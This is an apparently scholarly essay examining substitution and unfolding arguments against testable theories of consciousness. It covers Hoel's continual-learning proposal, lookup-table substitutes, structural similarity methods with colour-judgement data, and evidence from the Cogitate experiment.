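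Suppose a machine stores which of two pictures it was shown last and answers "I see a cat" or "I see a dog" when someone asks what it sees. It needs only resets, so its group complexity is zero and the theory implies that it sees nothing. A second machine lights a lamp at every eighth press of a button and answers "I feel nothing" whenever someone asks. Counting to eight gives it a group complexity of one, so the theory implies that it is conscious. The theory's predictions contradict both machines' reports, even though the predictions would be the same for any program with the same inputs and outputs.

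Nobody would trust reports from machines this simple, so the example is not a serious test of group complexity. It does show that the fourth step is invalid as it stands, because a theory can depend entirely on behaviour and still be false by the experimenter's standards. Kleiner and Hoel's original theorem allows for this, since under it a strictly dependent theory is either already falsified or unfalsifiable. Hoel's version leaves out the first possibility.

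The argument does support the weaker conclusion that, if a theory's predictions depend only on f, measurements of a system's interior matter only as evidence about f. Someone who already knew f would learn nothing more from them. But nobody knows f for a person. An experimenter sees perhaps a few hundred of a participant's answers, whereas f covers every possible sequence of inputs. Internal measurements can help fill the gap. An observer who has seen a tollbooth take three coins cannot tell whether it lifts its barrier at the eighth or the ninth, but could find out from its circuit diagram. With a theory based on f, researchers could therefore use brain data to make predictions that the participant's answers so far do not settle, and later answers could count against those predictions.

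### Which theories remain exposed?

An input-output theory is untestable if it infers experience from behaviour by the same rule as the experimenter, but it can be wrong if it uses a different rule. The same is true of state functionalism if it treats all states that lead to the same behaviour as one state. If it distinguishes more states, as with the two tollbooths that count to eight and to sixteen, it is open to substitutions and faces the first horn of the dilemma.

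Algorithmic functionalism also faces the first horn, and most computational theories of consciousness are probably of this kind. In his 2026 paper on qualiaphobic networks, Hoel distinguishes computational functionalism from behaviourism because it requires reasoning about a system's internal workings. This protects it from the charge of triviality, but two systems can then behave alike and still differ in the internal workings that the theory treats as relevant. Kanai and Ma avoid triviality in a similar way, by extending their definition to cover internal measurements and interventions, such as disrupting a possible workspace to see whether specialised processes lose access to information. An unfolded network then no longer has to count as equivalent to the recurrent original, so a theory built on their definition can make different predictions for two systems that give the same reports.

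Global workspace theory is harder to classify because, as Ganesh points out, its proponents describe the workspace partly in terms of neural architecture but state the main idea more abstractly, as the selection, amplification and broadcasting of information. Doerig and colleagues built a small feed-forward model of a workspace. Ganesh argues that one can always construct a Level-1 version of such a theory, and that a substitution therefore refutes only the version tied to a particular architecture.

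But constructing that version may remove what made the theory distinctive. Broadcasting requires a sender and several receivers, but a finite-state automaton has only global states and no parts that could send information to each other. A Level-1 version would have to identify a workspace from behaviour alone. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, a purely functional workspace could be a giant look-up table, and there is not yet a principled way to tell which input-output functions imply a workspace.

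If global workspace theory keeps its senders and receivers, it is open to substitutions. Some researchers have argued that the Perceiver, a type of artificial neural network, has a global workspace. Hoel replies that a look-up table, a network with a single hidden layer or the shortest program could replace it without changing its outputs, and that a workspace theory would then have to change its prediction. Higher-order theory has the same problem if it requires one internal state to represent another, because a substitute can give the same reports without containing two such states.

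## Can reports and predictions be partly dependent?

One of the two theorems assumes that a system's internal data can change freely while its report stays the same, and the other assumes that the report fixes the internal data completely. Kleiner and Hoel call anything in between lenient dependency. In 2021 they knew of no theory, and no way of testing theories, with this kind of dependency, but they considered it one of only two ways out of their dilemma. Hoel has since proposed a candidate, theories on which consciousness requires continual learning.

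### Between independence and strict dependence

The masked-word experiment illustrates lenient dependence. Suppose nothing can answer "yes" without ignition, but a "no" can occur with or without it. Three of the four combinations of report and brain activity are then possible. The data are not independent, because one combination is missing, and they are not strictly dependent, because a "no" leaves open whether there was ignition. Under this supposition, the theory that ignition is necessary but not sufficient for seeing the word never conflicts with a report. The theory is still testable, because we can conceive of a "yes" without ignition, and observing one would refute it.

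The energy of a gas and the reading on a thermometer are also related in this loose way. The problem in the masked-word case is the claim that *nothing* can answer "yes" without ignition. A suitably programmed computer can, so the missing combination becomes possible once computers count as substitutes. The theorist needs an internal property that any system must have if it gives the experimenter the same evidence of experience.

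Kleiner and Hoel suggest that experimenters could find new kinds of inference, or that theorists could design theories whose predictions are partly linked to the inferences. They expect that either would require a major change in the field, and they give no example.

A theory that avoids both theorems may still face a universal substitution. In their appendix, Kleiner and Hoel show that one exists even under weak independence, where the internal data can shift only as far as the nearest incompatible prediction. Hoel's later definition of lenient dependence, in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, excludes such cases. It requires that a theory avoid strict dependence and that no definable universal substitution produce widespread mismatches. A theorist who finds some link between brain and report must therefore also show that the known substitutes fail.

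### Learning and static systems

The usual substitutes reproduce a fixed input-output function f, which always gives the same output for the same input. A person who sees the same masked word many times, however, may get better at spotting it, answering "no" on the first trial and "yes" on the thirtieth. Hoel writes Δf for the change that learning makes to a system's input-output function.

Hoel calls a system static (Δf = 0) if the same input always yields the same output, setting aside randomness and any internal changes that the inputs did not cause. A table with one answer for each stimulus is static. If it outputs "no" for the masked word on the first trial, it outputs "no" on the thirtieth, and an experimenter who repeats the trial will notice that the answer hasn't changed. A static system therefore cannot replace a learner in an experiment that is sensitive to Δf. In *Proving (literally)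 that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, Hoel allows that a table might match a learner at one "time slice", but it would not go on to learn in the same way.

This gives learning an advantage over Φ. Unfolding a network can remove Φ without changing its behaviour, whereas a person who stopped learning would soon behave differently. The link between learning and observed behaviour is also only partial, because a change in someone's brain today may affect how they would respond in countless later situations, of which an experimenter will observe only a few.

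Hoel argues that the learning must be going on whenever the theory predicts consciousness, so it is not enough that a system can learn or has learned in the past. Suppose a theory implied that a person stays conscious for an hour in which their brain does not change through learning. A static network could give the same answers during that hour, and the theory would face the original dilemma again. He thinks some existing theories may qualify, including versions of predictive processing, on which the brain keeps revising a model of the world to reduce its prediction errors. Others may not, because they depend only on past learning.

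Hoel cites evidence that the brain can change quickly enough. Neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular place can acquire this response in a single trial. He speculates that every experience may have to leave a trace to be an experience, but the evidence shows only that fast changes happen. People with severe amnesia are conscious although they form few lasting memories, so the relevant kind of learning would have to include changes that soon fade. Hoel also regards continual learning as only a necessary condition, so his proposal constrains theories of consciousness but is not yet a theory itself.

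Whether a system counts as static is also a poor guide to whether it learns. The tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight coins is not static, because the effect of each coin depends on how many came before it, but few people would say that the tollbooth learns. Its two circuits can replace each other even though neither is static, so excluding static systems does not rule out some of the simplest known substitutions.

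### Why a plastic network resists unfolding

Hoel builds on a result from *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger, 2025). The paper considers recurrent neural networks with rapid plasticity, which means that the strengths of their connections change quickly while they run. The original unfolding argument, which Schurger co-wrote with Doerig and others, describes a feed-forward copy with fixed connections. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues prove that such a copy cannot remain equivalent to a plastic network.

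In an ordinary recurrent network, the activity h changes from step to step, but the connection strengths W do not. In a plastic network, W changes as well, in a way that depends on the activity h_t and the input x_t:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t, W_{t−1})

W_t = G(W_{t−1}, h_t, x_t).

The same input can therefore have a different effect later, even if the activity is the same as before. Closer To Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, a summary that O'Reilly-Shah checked, says that a static network moves through a space of states, while a plastic one moves through a space of functions.

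O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues support their conclusion with several kinds of proof, based partly on how the network's history affects it, how it responds to disturbances, how its complexity grows and how many resources a copy would need. According to Closer To Truth, they show that no static feed-forward network can stay equivalent over unbounded time. The environment reacts to the system, so nobody can specify the inputs in advance. Any system that stayed equivalent indefinitely would have to be plastic itself and interact with its surroundings in the same way. O'Reilly-Shah thinks a system with an identical process would also be conscious, so it would not be a counterexample to his theory.

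The restriction to unbounded time matters, because ordinary recurrent networks already resist unfolding in this sense. The unit that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of pulses has no plasticity, yet its feed-forward copy with room for four inputs can go wrong at the fifth. For a limited time, a plastic network can be unrolled too. One can treat the activity and the connection strengths together as a single larger state, s = (h, W). The two equations then become one:

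s_t = H(s_{t−1}, x_t).

The rule H never changes, so a feed-forward network can approximate it once for each time step and pass the result to the next step. This network needs more nodes than the original because it has to represent the original's connection strengths as well as its activity.

The substitute also doesn't need advance information about which inputs will arrive, as long as it can handle all the possible ones. This is harder when inputs vary continuously, and in a chaotic system even a tiny error in the copy can grow until the two behave differently. These are serious obstacles to copying a brain, but they concern the size and precision of the copy. Hoel similarly objects that many of the proofs depend on limited resources, so they don't exclude an infinite static system that contains every possible history. He adds that they leave open whether recurrence or plasticity protects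 the network.

O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues conclude that if consciousness arises from neural processes that extend over time, and not from a static relation between inputs and outputs, the unfolding argument has these limits.

### A table of whole histories

A table can reproduce a learner if it lists an answer for each history of inputs instead of for each input. A simple learning machine, for example, might have one connection, whose strength starts at zero. On each trial, an experimenter shows the machine a word or a blank screen. Each word raises the strength by one. The machine answers "yes" to a word once the strength has reached three, and otherwise it answers "no".

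An experiment of three trials has two possible histories after the first trial, four after the second and eight after the third, 14 in total. The machine answers "yes" only after the history "word, word, word". A table with one entry for each history, together with a record of the inputs so far, gives the same answer as the machine on every trial, though it contains no connection that grows stronger.

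For 20 trials, the number of entries is

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150.

With one bit for each answer, this takes about a quarter of a megabyte. The size roughly doubles with every further trial, so 40 trials would need about 275 gigabytes. A table for a human life would be extremely large but finite, as long as the life has a limited number of steps and a limited number of possible inputs at each. Hoel asks whether such a table can cover every possible history without relying on infinities, since learners also respond to new inputs. But in an experiment, a screen with a limited number of pixels and colours can show only a limited number of images, including unfamiliar ones.

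Hoel excludes such tables for two reasons. First, a table that receives the history as well as the current input x is not static by his definition. Second, the table's input is (x, history), whereas the learner's is only x, and he concludes that the table fails as a substitute because the two systems don't have the same kind of input.

The table with its record is not static, since it answers "no" to the first word and "yes" to the third, so his result about static systems doesn't apply to it. That doesn't settle whether its input differs from the learner's, which depends on where we draw its boundary. If the table and the record are in one box with a camera, the box receives one image at a time and gives one answer, just as the learner does. An experimenter who relies on the answers has the same inference data in both cases. The record is part of the box's internal data, as the connection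 strength is part of the machine's, and a substitution allows internal data to differ.

Excluding substitutes that use the history of inputs as well as the current one would also undermine the original unfolding argument, which Hoel relies on against IIT. The unrolled copy of the odd-or-even unit stores its earlier inputs in a chain of nodes, so it too would be excluded, and the argument would fail for any recurrent network that uses its memory. Hoel could count the whole sequence of inputs as a single input to both the network and its copy, but then he would have to allow the same for learners, and the table would have the same input as the learner.

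Hoel applies the same distinction to language models. A baseline model receives the entire conversation again with each new prompt, so he regards it as a static system that imitates learning through external memory.

Hoel cannot use size as an objection to history tables. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta objects that the table for even a small language model would need about 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, so nobody could ever observe its behaviour. A reply under the post, written from the standpoint of Hoel's paper, answers that substitutes need not be physically constructible.

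Hoel also considers replacing the learner with a series of static systems, one for each stage of its learning. He objects that someone would have to keep monitoring the original to know which system should come next, so nobody could test the series on its own. This is a good objection if nobody knows how the original learns. But we do know how the machine with one connection learns, so we can prepare a static system for every connection strength in advance and choose between them by counting words. We can't do this for a person at present, but we also don't know the fixed function f that a static substitute for a person would have to reproduce.

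### Same behaviour, different plasticity

A learning theory must also avoid the second horn, where predictions simply follow the reports. Hoel's proof that it does uses latent learning, which changes a system without immediately affecting its behaviour. In the classic example, a rat explores a maze that contains no food and seems to learn nothing. When food appears, the rat finds it faster than a rat new to the maze would.

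The proof compares two systems that behave identically but differ in their plasticity. Let o and o′ be the data from the two. The experimenter infers experience from behaviour and the theory predicts it from plasticity, so

inf(o) = inf(o′), but pred(o) ≠ pred(o′).

The behaviour therefore does not determine the prediction, and Hoel concludes that strict dependence cannot hold.

But the first horn requires exactly this, a pair of systems with the same inference and different predictions. Hoel's own proof describes the pair as "a static substitution". The formula doesn't guarantee a mismatch, because two different predictions can overlap. If one system is learning and the other has stopped, however, a theory that makes experience depend on learning implies that the first may be conscious and the second is not. If the experimenter infers from their shared behaviour that both are conscious,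 the theory is wrong about the second. One such pair is not a universal substitution, but Hoel gives no reason to think that latent learning can occur with some reports and not with others.

Testing over a longer period can rule out a substitution, but it can also undo the proof that the theory avoids strict dependence. Two rats may behave alike on Monday, although only one has learned the maze, and differ on Tuesday when there is food. If the inference data include Tuesday's behaviour, the rats no longer give the same data and cannot be substituted for each other. The proof also fails, because it required the rats to behave alike.

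A substitution then remains only if two systems could also behave alike in every later test and still differ in plasticity. The learner with one connection and its history table do so for as long as the table lasts. A theory that requires a connection to grow stronger gives them different predictions and faces the first horn. A theorist could instead say that the table learns too, because its answers change in the same way. But if all systems whose answers change in the same way must get the same prediction, then complete behaviour fixes the prediction, and the theory has the same difficulty as Ganesh's state functionalism.

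Experimenters never observe all of a system's behaviour, so learning theories can still yield some testable predictions. Researchers could measure changes in a rat's brain on Monday, predict that it will find the food quickly on Tuesday, and turn out to be wrong. But they would be testing whether these changes improve the rat's performance. Someone who thinks that the rat's experience of the maze depends on ignition can accept the same prediction. Longer tests help to establish what the rat has learned, but they support a claim about its experience only if learning is evidence of experience.

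Hoel needs something like this assumption because his theory has to make predictions about each moment. On any single trial, a frozen copy of a learner gives the same answer as the learner. To avoid a mismatch, the experimenter must trust the learner's "yes" but not the copy's, on the grounds that only the learner will later show that it has changed. That is a substantial rule about whose reports count. It is arguably more neutral than trusting only systems with feedback, because people can observe learning without looking inside the system. But simple software also learns, and few people take this as a sign that it has experiences.

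### Substitutes that learn

Hoel's result covers only static substitutes for a learner. He says that any other substitute must either learn or have one of the defects he finds in history tables and series of static systems. But substitutes that learn are easy to find. For example, an ordinary computer can simulate a small plastic network by updating connection strengths stored in memory. The simulation gives the same answers as a physical network with the same connections and improves in the same way, but IIT may assign the computer a different experience. Adding a learning requirement to IIT would therefore not protect it.

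Hoel's theorem about shortest programs leads to the same problem. The theorem applies to any computable function, and if a learner follows a computable rule, the function from its whole history of inputs to its next answer is computable. A shortest program therefore exists that gives all the learner's answers, whatever inputs arrive and however long the learner runs. This program needs working memory, but it need not contain anything like a synapse.

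Neural networks can adapt without changing their connections. The networks in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* had to navigate environments whose walls changed on every trial. After training, their connections were fixed, but they adapted to each new layout through their activity and performed nearly as well as networks trained in a single environment. So an experimenter who sees a system adjust to new surroundings can't conclude that its connections are changing.

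The distinction between changing connections and changing activity can also depend on how one describes the network. The psychologist Samuel Gershman and co-authors discuss recurrent networks whose state is a two-dimensional table of numbers. One can read these numbers as the network's current activity, or as the strengths of connections that change with each input and serve as short-term memory. If consciousness requires changing connections, a theorist has to say which reading is correct, and cannot determine this from the network's behaviour.

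*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes two agents that update their states by the same rule. One runs without interruption. The other saves its updated state to an external store and shuts down, and a new process starts from the saved copy. The paper's theory requires physical continuity, among other things, so only the uninterrupted agent can meet its conditions over the whole period. If the two agents start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they can give the same answers and learn the same things. An experimenter who relies on their behaviour, including how it changes, then has no reason to infer that their experiences differ.

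Hoel suggests a stricter notion that might exclude some of these cases. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for computation that is inseparable from the hardware that performs it. Hoel imagines a corresponding "mortal learning", in which an input changes the system without anything being read from or written to a separate memory. He thinks a system with such a memory could not replace a mortal learner, because the memory would change the scope of its input. This repeats his objection to history tables, and the same reply applies, using the example of the box with a camera. A separate memory is part of a system's interior, and two systems can differ in whether they have one while their answers still change together.

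Theories that connect consciousness with quantum effects may be another candidate besides learning. Hoel also mentions these theories, and in a discussion on the blog jacktlab he describes them as the closest modern equivalent of interactionist dualism. They might resist substitution because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). But a substitute has to reproduce only a system's reports, so the theorem would help only if those reports depended on the quantum state in a way that no other mechanism could imitate.

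## Can the structure of experience supply better data?

The masked-word experiment collects a single "yes" or "no", which almost any machine could imitate. Some researchers want richer data about how experiences relate to one another. For example, red looks more like orange than like green, one tone sounds higher than another, and one spot appears to the left of another. A theory tested against such data has to predict a pattern of similarities, orders or positions, which is much harder to get right by luck.

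### Relations instead of single answers

In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Kleiner (2024) argues that reports contain very little information compared with the experiences they describe. Someone who reports seeing red leaves out the exact shade and everything else they saw at that moment. A "yes" or "no" answer carries at most one bit of information. Eight colours form 28 pairs, so a participant who rates the dissimilarity of each pair from 0 to 8 can convey up to about 89 bits.

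Kleiner compares the structure of experience to a map. A hiker with a map can find her position from a few angles between landmarks, because the map already contains the rest of the information. If researchers knew the structure of someone's colour experiences, they might likewise learn much more from a short report than they do now, though nobody has yet worked out how to do this. Few theories could use such data yet. Kleiner cites a list of at least 39 theories, most of which only sort states or stimuli into conscious and unconscious. Kleiner knows of only two theories that define a space of experiences with relations between them: IIT and the less well-known expected float entropy minimisation.

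*A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (Fink, Kob and Lyre, 2021) defends neurophenomenal structuralism, which Lyre later developed into a broader research programme. The view assumes that, at least for scientific purposes, an experience is defined by its relations to other experiences. A particular shade of red, for example, is the one that resembles orange to one degree and green to another. The view also assumes that brain activity mirrors these relations. On this view, activity in some part of the brain can be the basis of colour experience only if it preserves the similarities between colours. Fink and colleagues call this the structural similarity constraint.

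They illustrate the constraint with a 2009 study by Brouwer and Heeger, who showed people eight colours, evenly spaced around the colour circle, and recorded activity in the visual cortex. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) reports that the researchers could use activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to tell which colour a person was looking at, but the similarities between the activity patterns did not follow the colour circle. In V4, a later area, they did. The constraint rules out V1 as the basis of colour experience and leaves V4 as a candidate. Kob warns that the circle appears only after researchers compress the recordings into a few dimensions, and that they choose how many to keep.

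According to Kob, an advantage of this method is that the colours were easy to see, so nobody has to ask whether the participants really saw them. But psychologists construct the colour circle from people's behaviour: their similarity ratings, the smallest differences they can detect, or how they arrange samples on a table. Each of these methods has known weaknesses. People may rate one thing as more similar to a second than the second is to the first, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. They may also be able to tell apart stimuli that look the same to them.

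Some experimenters use reaction times as a less deliberate measure. In one task, people searched for an item of one kind among items of another, and they took longer to find a car among houses than a face among houses. The experimenters took a slow search as a sign that the two kinds look alike. Ratings, arrangements and reaction times are all reports in Kleiner and Hoel's broad sense, so the substitution argument applies to them too.

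### Same ratings, different distances

Suppose a participant rates how different three colours look, and a researcher measures how far apart the corresponding patterns of brain activity are. According to the theory under test, the experienced differences are proportional to these internal distances. A substitute then takes part in the same experiment.

| Pair | Reported dissimilarity | Internal distance, participant | Internal distance, substitute |
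|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Red and green | 8 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Orange and green | 7 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

The participant passes, because multiplying each internal distance by ten gives the rating. This test is stricter than asking the participant to name the colours. If the distance between red and green had been 0.2 and the distance between red and orange 0.8, the participant could still have named every colour correctly, but the theory would have failed.

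The substitute has three units, one for each colour. Red is 100, orange is 010 and green is 001, so any two colours differ in two of the three units, a distance of 0.67. When an experimenter shows the substitute red and orange, it looks up that pair in a separate list of ratings and answers "2". Its ratings match the participant's, so the experimenter infers the same structure of experience. But the theory implies that the substitute's three colours look equally different from one another. Rescaling the distances doesn't help, because the single value that best fits 2, 8 and 7 is their average, about 5.7, which is still 3.7 too high for red and orange.

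One can build such a substitute for any set of ratings. If the three ratings are not all equal, the same three-unit code works with a different list. If they are all equal, one can choose a code with unequal distances. If systems with matching distances are also possible, every set of ratings has a substitution, so the substitution is universal.

Adding more colours makes the test harder for a theory to pass, but it barely complicates the substitute, which only needs a stored list of ratings. A thousand shades form 499,500 pairs, and a phone can easily store a rating for each. A substitute that could also discuss the colours would have to be far more complicated, but the same is true when the data are single answers.

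### Matching colours without labels

In the example, the experimenter knows which internal state goes with which colour. A newer method, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, compares two structures without this information. Suppose a second person rates the same three colours, but the researcher sees them only as A, B and C. The dissimilarities are 7 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 8 for A and C. These match the first participant's ratings exactly if C is red, B is orange and A is green. If the researcher swaps red and orange, two of the three dissimilarities are off by one.

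The method looks for the matching with the smallest total discrepancy. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* gives the formula:

GWD = min_Γ Σ_{i,j,k,l} |D_ij − D′_kl|² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the dissimilarity between items i and j in the first structure, and D′_kl is the dissimilarity between k and l in the second. Γ_ik is how strongly the method matches i with k. In the three-colour example, the minimum is zero.

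Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used the method on similarity judgements of 93 colours (4,278 pairs) from people with typical colour vision, people with atypical colour vision, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to their 2023 preprint, they first correlated the structures with the labels in place, then aligned them without labels and counted how many colours the method matched correctly. The structure from people with typical colour vision aligned well with GPT-4's and less well with GPT-3.5's.

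Alignment without labels can reveal differences that a correlation might hide. The study of material perception compared how people judged materials by sight with how they described them in words. The two structures agreed on broad categories, but the alignment could not match individual items one to one.

These studies compare one set of reports with another, so they do not directly test any theory that predicts experience from internal workings. They do show that a machine very different from a human visual system can produce much of the structure of human colour judgements. GPT-4's judgements are similar to people's but not identical, so it is not a full substitute for a participant. But an experimenter who takes this structure as evidence of colour experience has to explain why it isn't evidence in GPT-4's case.

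Naotsugu Tsuchiya, one of Kawakita's co-authors, has a broader programme of characterising each experience by its relations to others. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the relations between them. The Yoneda lemma, a basic result in category theory, implies that an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism, which means apart from differences that don't affect those relations.

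Relations pick out an individual experience only if the structure has no symmetries. Eight evenly spaced hues on a perfect circle have 16 symmetries, because one can rotate the circle in eight steps and also flip it over. None of these changes the distances between hues, so one can't tell from the distances alone which hue is red. The full space of human colours is much less regular. For example, yellows can be lighter than blues, which helps to tell them apart. Kleiner therefore distinguishes structural approaches, which use mathematical structure to describe experience, from structuralist ones, which assume that structure is enough to identify each experience. An experimenter can use similarity data without making that assumption.

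### Newman's problem

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for Bertrand Russell's structuralism that also affects the search for colour structure in the brain. If any relation among its members counts, a collection with enough members has whatever structure one likes. For example, we can call three pebbles red, orange and green and stipulate that the "distances" between them are 2, 8 and 7. The pebbles then have the structure of the participant's colour ratings, and this required no fact about them except their number.

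Brain researchers face a milder version of this problem. Nobody proposes to count relations like these, but researchers can choose from many brain areas, time windows and measures of distance. Three unequal distances can be ranked in six ways. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated measures and each ranking is equally likely, the chance that at least one measure gives the right ranking is about 97 per cent. With eight colours, there are 28 distances, and matching their full ranking by luck would be practically impossible. But researchers usually accept a good correlation, which is easier to find if they search widely.

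Kleiner makes a related point about the claim that some mapping from experience to the brain preserves structure. If only one of the two structures is known in advance, the claim is empty, because one can define the other to fit.

Kob replies that the relations that count are similarities between experienced qualities and distances between patterns of neural activity, so the stipulated distances between the pebbles do not qualify. Kob concedes that choosing a measure of neural distance is not simple, since there are many. Researchers can reduce this freedom by choosing the measure before they see the data. *Beyond Accommodation*, an IIT-based commentary on functionalist theories, similarly insists on separating predictions from explanations that theorists fit to known results.

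Kob also argues that the neural distances must have effects in the brain, and there is evidence that they do. In the search task, distances between activity patterns in the visual cortex accounted for how long people took to find one kind of item among items of another kind. Other research found that differences between people's neural distances correlate with differences in their behaviour.

These restrictions answer Newman, but they do not protect a theory from substitution. A theory based on the distances between activity patterns is wrong about the three-unit substitute, whose distances are all equal. A defender could reply that these distances play no part in producing the substitute's ratings, and that the theory should use the relation that produces them. In the substitute, this is the list, which contains the numbers 2, 8 and 7, so prediction and report agree again. But any system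 that rates colours must have some internal relation that produces its ratings. If the theory accepts any such relation, agreement is guaranteed and the second horn of the dilemma applies. A theorist who wants a lenient dependence between the two kinds of data would need a physically describable relation found in every system that gives the same ratings. Neither Kob nor Kleiner proposes one.

The structural similarity constraint also favors some theories over others. Kleiner points out that IIT calculates the structure of an experience from a physical description of a system, and that this calculation does not preserve the structure of the description. Requiring experience to mirror physical structure would therefore rule out IIT before anyone tested it. Kleiner sees no good reason for this requirement. For example, the code of a computer game determines every scene on the screen, but it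 is not arranged like the scenes.

### Structural tests on people

Structural data are most useful for comparing people. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* (Fink, 2024) recommends How-Tests, in which researchers use differences between people's brains to predict how their experiences will differ. Some of these tests concern spatial experience. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. Researchers predicted that the illusion would be stronger in people whose V1 has a smaller surface area.

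Another test uses binocular rivalry. When one image replaces the other in perception, the change often spreads across the visual field like a wave. If signals travel at the same speed in everyone's brain, the wave should take longer to cross a larger V1. Fink reports that researchers used this reasoning to predict differences between individuals.

Such predictions can fail, and testing them does not require deciding whether a machine, an animal or a sleeping person is conscious. A successful prediction supports the claim that V1 influences how things look. It is weaker evidence that the experience takes place in V1, because V1 sends signals to later areas, and someone who locates the experience in one of those areas can make the same prediction. The colour study counted against V1 as the basis of colour experience, although V1 could still be the basis of spatial experience.

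Fink also holds that a hypothesis about a neural feature loses credibility if that feature can change without a change in experience. If a computer simulation of a visual system gave the same judgements of size without having a V1 of any particular area, its reports would suggest that V1's area can change while experience stays the same. Fink avoids this problem by testing only humans.

### Starting from one's own experience

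If structural data are still reports, a theorist might try to do without reports and start from their own experience, as supporters of IIT do. Negro (2020), in *Phenomenology-first versus third-person approaches in the science of consciousness*, defends this approach against the unfolding argument. Negro argues that theories built this way are grounded in experience and not circular, and that falsifiability is not an adequate criterion for separating science from non-science.

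The first reply responds to the complaint that supporters of IIT have no reason apart from the theory itself to deny that a feed-forward copy has experience. Negro holds that they do, because the theory rests on features that each of us can find in our own experience. If every experience is unified, and unity in a physical system requires feedback, then a purely feed-forward system has no experience, whatever it reports.

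This argument depends mostly on its second premise, which does not come from introspection. Experience may well be unified, but nobody finds feedback loops by attending to their experience. A theorist who starts from unity also has to choose between measures of integration such as neural complexity and Φ, which give different results for the tollbooth circuits.

Kleiner and Hoel object more generally that a theory based on experience could avoid testing only if it were the only theory derivable from it. No such derivation exists, and critics have argued that the features IIT starts from are compatible with other physical postulates. Kleiner and Hoel add that we don't know what non-human experience is like or which systems have it. A theory derived from human experience might therefore miss something, even if the derivation were flawless.

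Uniqueness is a fair demand on someone who wants to do without experiments altogether, but Negro can defend the weaker claim that experience gives us reasons to prefer some theories to others. For instance, a woman looking at a red square can reject a theory that implies she is unconscious, without first hearing herself report the square. Usher and colleagues, who include Negro, accordingly propose that researchers use first-person evidence alongside neural and behavioural data.

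Herzog and colleagues agree that the dispute depends on whether first-person experience can support a theory independently of data that others can observe. They argue that it cannot, because science relies on measurement, and experience can be measured only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between the two. They also object to treating one's own experience as a truth that needs no support from data.

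Their objection is strongest when researchers disagree. If one of them finds that her visual experience has a certain structure and another does not, they have to compare descriptions, draw diagrams or rate similarities, which means relying on reports again. The objection is less convincing when applied to the woman looking at the red square, who has evidence about her own case whether or not anyone else can use it. But her evidence doesn't extend to the feed-forward copy. She can check whether a theory is right about what she sees, but the theories in dispute may differ only about the copy.

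## Does the problem remain if evidence is weighed instead of used to refute?

Kleiner and Hoel's theorems concern whether a theory can be refuted, but scientists often keep a theory that has failed some tests, and they trust some theories more than others without having refuted any. A defender of the ignition theory could therefore accept that some possible machine answers "yes" without ignition, but argue that years of agreement between ignition and people's answers outweigh that case.

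Whether this reply works depends on the standard of evidence. For Popper, a theory has to risk failure, and a failure counts against it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos instead judged a series of theories by whether it kept producing new predictions that came true. Bayesians give each theory a probability and adjust it as evidence comes in. Someone who reasons by abduction, or inference to the best explanation, accepts the theory that would best explain the observations.

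### The assumptions behind a prediction

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a theory yields predictions only together with other assumptions. Suppose that a theory T and the auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ jointly imply an observation. If researchers don't make that observation, they can conclude only that

not (T and A₁ and … and Aₙ).

At least one of these claims is false, but logic doesn't determine which. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They then found Neptune close to where their calculations had placed it. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, they looked for another planet near the Sun, but there was none, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

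In *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, Negro (2024) sorts the claims of IIT and global workspace theory into layers. IIT's core includes its claims about what every experience is like and its identification of consciousness with integrated information. The exact formula for Φ lies further out, since supporters have revised it several times while keeping the core. The prediction that the back of the brain is sufficient for conscious perception lies further out still. It requires both the formula and the anatomical assumption that neurons there form grids with a high Φ.

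The core claim of global workspace theory is that broadcasting makes information conscious. Deriving a prediction about the prefrontal cortex from this claim requires assuming that neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting and that they are densest in that region. Negro proposes that a failed prediction should count less against the theory the further it is from that core claim.

By this measure, a substitution is a more direct test of IIT than any brain scan. Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, but anyone can show that it is zero in a small feed-forward network without making assumptions about anatomy. The test's weak point is the assumption that the network's report indicates an experience. That assumption is fairly safe in an experiment on people, where the assumptions about anatomy are the doubtful ones.

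### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate experiment, by Ferrante and colleagues, shows how much room these assumptions leave for argument. Of the 256 participants, 120 had the blood flow in their brains tracked by a scanner, 102 had the magnetic fields around their heads recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Each of the four categories of image had 20 examples, seen from three angles. Supporters of both theories helped design the study, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For the scanner and magnetic recordings, the researchers used a third of the data to settle their methods of analysis and reported results from the rest.

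They tested three pairs of predictions.

| Theory | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Activity at the back of the brain carries the most information about the image, and prefrontal activity adds none | Yes |
| Global workspace | Prefrontal activity carries information about the image | Yes for its category, hardly at all for its orientation |
| IIT | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Yes for category, no for orientation |
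| Global workspace | Prefrontal activity rises when the image appears and again when it goes away | Only when it appears |
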